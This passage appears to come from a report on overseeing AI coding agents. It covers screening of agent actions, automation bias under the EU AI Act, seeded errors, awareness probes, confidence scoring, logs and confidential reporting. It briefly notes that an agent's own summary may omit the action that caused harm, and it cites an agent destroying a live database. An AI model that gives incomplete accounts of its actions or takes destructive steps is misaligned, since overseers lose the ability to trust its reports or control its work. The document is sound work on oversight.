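The person lets through about 87 safe actions but also 29 harmful ones. This is worthwhile only if blocking a safe action does more than a third as much harm as allowing a harmful one. That might be true when the harmful action misplaces a file, but clearly not when it deletes a database. A company could therefore let supervisors overrule the software on minor actions and require stronger evidence, or a different approach by the agent, for serious ones.

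Automated screening also makes the company rely on tests of the software, which the seller may have run itself, as Anthropic did. Software can miss the same kind of action every time, whereas a person who overlooks something once might notice it the next time. Companies should therefore test the screening on their own agents' work, and again whenever the agent or the classifier changes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

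The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes enabling supervisors to "remain aware" of this possible tendency. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and many systems used in areas such as education and criminal justice. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

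Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. They see a considerable risk that providers will just give supervisors a notice about the bias. In their view, an ineffective notice wouldn't satisfy the law, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The crew experiment supports part of their concern, since training about the bias reduced only commission errors.

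Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the display and writes the instructions, but the organisation using the system, which the EU AI Act calls the deployer, decides how much work supervisors have and how long they get for each decision. Article 26 requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty to make supervisors aware of it.

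Enforcement would be difficult. One bad decision doesn't prove bias, because the supervisor might have made the same mistake without the AI. People sometimes disagree about whether the decision was bad at all. Suppose an AI system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to a job interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. A supervisor who accepts the result may have deferred to the system, or considered the result and judged it fair.

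The Act's focus on automation bias might also encourage the opposite error. A provider could reduce automation bias by giving supervisors reasons to doubt everything the system produces, but supervisors might then reject a lot of good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on all the relevant biases. They accept that Article 14's cautious wording may reflect how little researchers know about preventing automation bias in high-risk AI.

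These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

An organisation can measure how well its supervisors detect failures by planting some. These *seeded errors* must be harmless, like the commands in Anthropic's experiment, which existed only as text in the approval prompt. To test how well people review finished work, an organisation could plant a silent defect in a copy of the code and remove it before release. The errors should resemble the failures the organisation fears most, and they should vary enough that people can't learn to recognise them.

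The company also needs to measure false alarms, so it should include safe actions that look a little suspicious, such as deleting a large temporary folder. If a supervisor flags one of the agent's real actions, an expert should check it before anyone counts it as a false alarm, because the supervisor may be right.

Suppose a team reviews 100 seeded errors and 100 safe actions before a training course, and the same number afterwards:

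| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 60 | 75 |
| Safe actions flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The course made the supervisors more willing to raise an alarm, but no better at telling harmful actions from safe ones. That change may be worth having if misses are serious, but the company could probably have got the same result by asking the supervisors to be more suspicious. If the company had counted only the seeded errors, the course would have looked like a clear success.

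It takes many tests to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They cite advice that decisions with consequences for individuals require at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of tests:

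new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. Starting from 100 tests and a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If 1% of a developer's 60 daily prompts were seeded, 390 tests would take more than two years. A team of 50 developers would get 100 tests in less than four days. The numbers could be quite different for supervising agents than for screening baggage, but a company will almost certainly learn how well its team catches failures much sooner than how well any one member does.

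This is a good reason not to use the early results to reward or punish individuals. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring supervisors is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of serving its purpose. A supervisor who will lose a bonus for missing a test has an incentive to learn what the tests look like.

Planting errors also makes failures more common, which may itself lead supervisors to catch more of them. Their scores would then be somewhat better than their performance on ordinary days, especially if the company plants many errors. To test whether a remedy works, the company should therefore give it to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors and plant errors at the same rate for everyone.

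## How can supervisors' reports be made more accurate?

Planted errors can measure what supervisors catch, but a company still has to ask them what they checked, what they thought the agent was doing and what nearly went wrong. The best way to ask depends on why the answer might be wrong:

| Why a report may be wrong | What may help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors don't know what they failed to notice | Factual questions during the task, eye tracking | Questions disturb the task, and eye tracking doesn't measure understanding |
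| They are too confident | Scored probabilities, questions about specific evidence | Someone has to find out whether the work was correct |
| Their memory has changed | Time-stamped logs, reports written before the outcome is known | Logs don't record beliefs, and early reports take time |
| They fear blame | Confidential reporting with limited immunity | The number of reports doesn't show how often incidents happen |
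| The question is embarrassing | Randomised response | It estimates a rate for a group only |

### Factual questions during the task

People can't accurately rate their awareness of things they haven't noticed, so researchers ask them about the situation instead. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s:

1. The researchers work out what a person doing the task needs to know, and write questions about it at all three levels of situation awareness.
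2. They start a simulation, then freeze it at a moment the participant can't predict and blank the screens.
3. The participant answers a random selection of the questions from memory.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of the moment when it stopped.
5. They restart the simulation, and usually freeze it again later.

A supervisor of a coding agent might be asked which folder the agent is working in, whether its next command could affect the live database, and what it will do if the tests pass. Alexey Grigorev would probably have been wrong about what the state file contained if someone had asked him a minute before he lost his database.

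The freeze interrupts the participant's train of thought. The questions also reveal what the researchers consider important, so participants may watch those things more closely afterwards. Because the screens are blank, a person who knows where to find a reading but hasn't memorised it gets no credit.

Live probes avoid the last problem. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay visible. The researcher first signals that a question is waiting, and the participant accepts it when ready. The delay before accepting roughly measures workload. The time taken to answer measures awareness, because someone who already knows the answer or where to look for it responds faster.

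However, a live probe adds a second task to the one the researchers are studying. Busy participants may put off answering until things are quiet, which is when awareness matters least. The question can also alert supervisors to something they had missed. If a researcher asks whether the agent is connected to the live database, the supervisor may check and only then discover that it is.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between measured situation awareness and performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 measurement tools and found limited evidence for most of them. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, but its usability raised concerns. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021; first published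 online in 2019) compared SAGAT with SPAM. Bakdash and colleagues criticised this synthesis for selecting significant results, and Endsley was also evaluating her own method, SAGAT.

A company can often pause a coding agent between actions, which is impossible with a real aircraft, so it could try something like SAGAT during ordinary work. However, any programs the agent had already started might keep running.

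### Eye movements

An eye tracker collects data without interrupting the supervisor. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. After waits of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers had to say whether the change went in the same direction as the previous one. The researchers analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when there was nothing to respond to.

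After longer waits, people responded more slowly. They had also looked around the display less, with fewer and longer fixations (periods when the gaze stays in one place). As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. Ficarella and colleagues interpret the changes linked to longer waits as disengagement from the task, and the changes over the session as falling vigilance. If they are right, eye tracking might distinguish a supervisor who has too little to do from one who needs a rest.

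The evidence for falling vigilance is indirect, because performance didn't get worse over the session. People were right about 90% of the time throughout, and if anything they became slightly faster. They may have been getting tired without monitoring any less well. The analysis also left out trials in which people gave no answer, and those trials may include the most serious lapses.

The researchers then trained a program to predict from people's eye movements whether their next response would be fast or slow. At best it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is far too inaccurate to tell whether a particular supervisor was paying attention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed the research on other bodily measures in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* because it was unclear which of them could predict awareness.

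Even a perfect eye tracker would show only where someone looked, not whether they took in what they saw.

### Scoring confidence

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which makes it hard to say how overconfident they were. If supervisors instead state the probability that their judgement is right, a company can score it once the truth is known. A common choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

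Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A supervisor's reported confidence can be scored by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Suppose a supervisor is right 40% of the time. If she always reports 90%, she scores 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, so her expected score is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. If she always reports 40%, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

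In general, if she is right with probability r and reports q, then

expected score = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when she reports the true probability, so she can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or by being modest. Without the squaring, the score would be the distance between her report and the outcome. She would then expect 0.48 for an honest 40% and 0.40 for reporting 0%, so she would do better by claiming to be certain that she was wrong.

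The Brier score rewards supervisors for reporting what they believe, but those beliefs may still be mistaken. Supervisors can learn from their scores only if someone finds out which judgements were wrong, and a silent defect may stay hidden for months. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the company already knows where they are.

A good Brier score can be misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a supervisor who never looks and always says "99% safe" has an expected score of 0.0099, where 0 is perfect. On a test in which half of the actions are harmful, the same answers would score about 0.49. A company should compare each supervisor's score with the score they would get by stating the overall rate of safe actions every time.

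### Asking what the supervisor tested

Asking a supervisor "What did you test?" may be better than asking for a probability, because the answer describes something another person can check. A probability doesn't show a manager why the supervisor is confident. In the billing task from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, someone who had only rerun the supplied example could honestly have claimed to be 90% confident. If asked what they had tested, they would have had to say "the supplied example", and a manager could have seen that they had never tried a refund. The question also helps with people who mistake effort for coverage, since a list of ten tests of ordinary charges clearly shows that they are all alike.

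It is better to begin with an open question, such as "What did you test?" A supervisor who is asked "Did you test a refund?" learns what to test, and may do it on the spot or just say yes. Doing the test could improve the code, but the answer no longer shows what they would have checked without the hint. Supervisors can also invent an answer or have an AI write one, so the company should compare some answers with a log.

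None of the experiments described so far compared this kind of question with a confidence rating. The closest evidence is METR's 2025 trial, in which developers' reports of how long each task took contradicted their general impression that AI had saved them time.

### Logs and early reports

Logs can preserve what happened, but an early report can also preserve what the supervisor believed at the time. In Grigorev's case, a time-stamped log could show when the agent unpacked the archive, when it announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, and when the deletion began. It couldn't show that he thought the agent was deleting only duplicates. If he had written "this will remove the duplicate servers and nothing else" before the command ran, the note would have recorded his belief before hindsight bias could alter it.

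For a risky action, a company could ask the supervisor for a note at the time, along with a list of what they have checked, and store it so that nobody can edit it later. If something goes wrong, the supervisor should write down what they remember before seeing the log or talking to colleagues. Seeing the log first would make it harder to tell what they remember from what they have just read. An investigator can then compare the note, the later account and the log.

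Danish air traffic control investigators also combine records with memory. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, they collect voice and radar recordings of an incident and then interview the controllers.

The log should come from the software that runs the agent's commands, because an agent's own summary may leave out the action that caused the harm. Notes take time to write, so if supervisors had to write one for every file an agent opened, they would probably start filling them in without thinking, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators' logs.

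### NASA's confidential reports

Logs and early notes won't make a frightened supervisor more willing to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. In American aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the system to a TWA crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, set up the programme the following year and soon handed the reports over to NASA.

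The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for people who file reports, confidentiality and limits on punishment. NASA time-stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for the reports and cannot use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

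The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

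The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a reason to report it even if someone else saw it. In the formula from the section on misreporting, q > R / C, what the pilot loses by owning up (R) falls close to zero, so reporting makes sense even if the chance of getting caught (q) is small.

NASA's protections exclude reports of crimes and accidents, which it passes on with names attached. Rafaela Vasquez could not have used such a system after the crash in Tempe, and someone who had deliberately watched a phone would not have qualified for the waiver even if there had been no crash. Under similar rules, a supervisor who misread a dangerous command would be protected, but one who knowingly skipped the review would not, although the company needs to hear about both.

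A complete amnesty would let people who behave recklessly escape punishment by filing a report. But limited immunity may cover most cases. In the foreword to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason writes that aviation organisations tend to judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable.

Confidentiality makes it safer to tell the truth, but doesn't guarantee that people will. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports it receives. There is some evidence that protection improves the quality of reports. Officials quoted in Rosenkrans's *Voluntary Revelations* (2012) said that air traffic controllers' reports became more candid and detailed after a new voluntary programme began, but this was their own judgement.

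### Denmark's reporting law

People may report fewer incidents when their reports are no longer confidential. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, who worked for the authority, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

In 2001 parliament changed the law to require pilots, controllers and others to report incidents or face a fine. The authorities could not punish them for what they reported, provided they reported it within 72 hours and it did not involve an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. Employers could still require retraining, but not as a punishment. The authority also gave each profession its own list of events to report, which should help when people would otherwise leave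 out an event because they don't think it counts.

GAIN Working Group E reports that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark's conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says flight reports rose by more than 75%.

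Danish air traffic had not become 65 times as dangerous in a year. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and on what share of them people report:

reports = incidents × share reported

If incidents fall from 100 to 80 but the share reported rises from 15% to 45%, reports rise from 15 to 36 even though flying has become safer. The new system also covered events that controllers had not previously reported, so the figures for aircraft coming too close to each other are a fairer comparison than the total.

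The same uncertainty applies when the number of reports falls. After a campaign in autumn 2002 about aircraft entering runways by mistake, reports of such events in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Christensen sees the decline as gradual improvement. The early rise may have occurred because the campaign taught people to report these events, and the later fall could mean either that there were fewer mistakes or that people were less interested in reporting them.

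The law made reporting compulsory and protected reporters at the same time, so we can't tell how much immunity contributed to the increase. The earlier fall is better evidence that fear matters, because it followed the loss of confidentiality alone. Reporting fell similarly after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's airport. The controllers received no punishment, but Moxon reports Eurocontrol's claim that the case led to a 50% drop in reports. Dekker and Laursen likewise describe large increases in reporting when systems become confidential and dramatic falls when reporters face exposure.

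A company therefore can't measure how common a mistake is just by counting voluntary reports. Surveying a large sample of people may not be enough either. NASA surveyed more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 to estimate how often safety incidents happened, but the National Research Council considered the survey too badly designed to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

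### Randomised response

Some people won't admit to a mistake even in an anonymous survey. In 1965 the economist Stanley Warner suggested letting chance hide the meaning of each answer. Suppose a company wants to know how many supervisors approved an agent's action last week without reading it. Each supervisor privately draws a card from a bag of ten. Seven cards say "I approved an action without reading it", and three say "I did not approve any action without reading it". The supervisor answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the card's statement is true, so the company can't tell which statement the answer refers to.

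The company can still estimate how common the behaviour is. Let π be the share of supervisors who did it, p the chance of drawing the first statement and λ the share who answer "yes". A "yes" comes either from someone who did it and drew the first statement, or from someone who didn't and drew the second:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives

λ = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

and therefore

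π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 54% of 400 supervisors answer "yes", the estimate is (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 60%.

Privacy makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the share answering "yes" is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.40 gives a standard error of about 6 points for the estimate, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 72%. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and randomised response would need nearly 2,600 people to match it. With 400 respondents, randomised response is therefore worth using only if lying would shift the direct result by at least about 6 points, assuming everyone follows the card.

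The answers also reveal a little about individuals. In this example, about 78% of those who say "yes" approved something without reading it, compared with 39% of those who say "no". Using fewer cards with the first statement would protect people better but make the estimate less precise. With five cards for each statement, the answers would reveal nothing about anyone, so the company could not calculate an estimate.

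The method fails if people don't follow the card. If one in ten supervisors always says "no" to be safe, the share answering "yes" falls to 48.6% and the estimate falls from 60% to about 47%. People may do this because they don't understand how the cards protect them or don't want to say "yes" to an embarrassing statement under any circumstances.

Evidence on whether randomised response works is mixed. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues' *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (2005) combined six studies in which researchers knew the truth about each respondent. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. In Höglinger and Jann's *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), more than 6,000 people played online dice games in which they could cheat, and were then asked whether they had. None of the versions of randomised response tested reduced misreporting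 compared with direct questions, and one led many honest players to give answers that counted as admissions.

Neither study involved people supervising AI. A company could test the method by asking supervisors about something its logs also record, such as whether they opened a file before approving changes to it, and comparing the estimate with the true rate. Even an accurate estimate would apply only to the group. The company might learn that 60% of its supervisors approve actions without reading them, but it would need logs or seeded errors to find out whose approvals to recheck.
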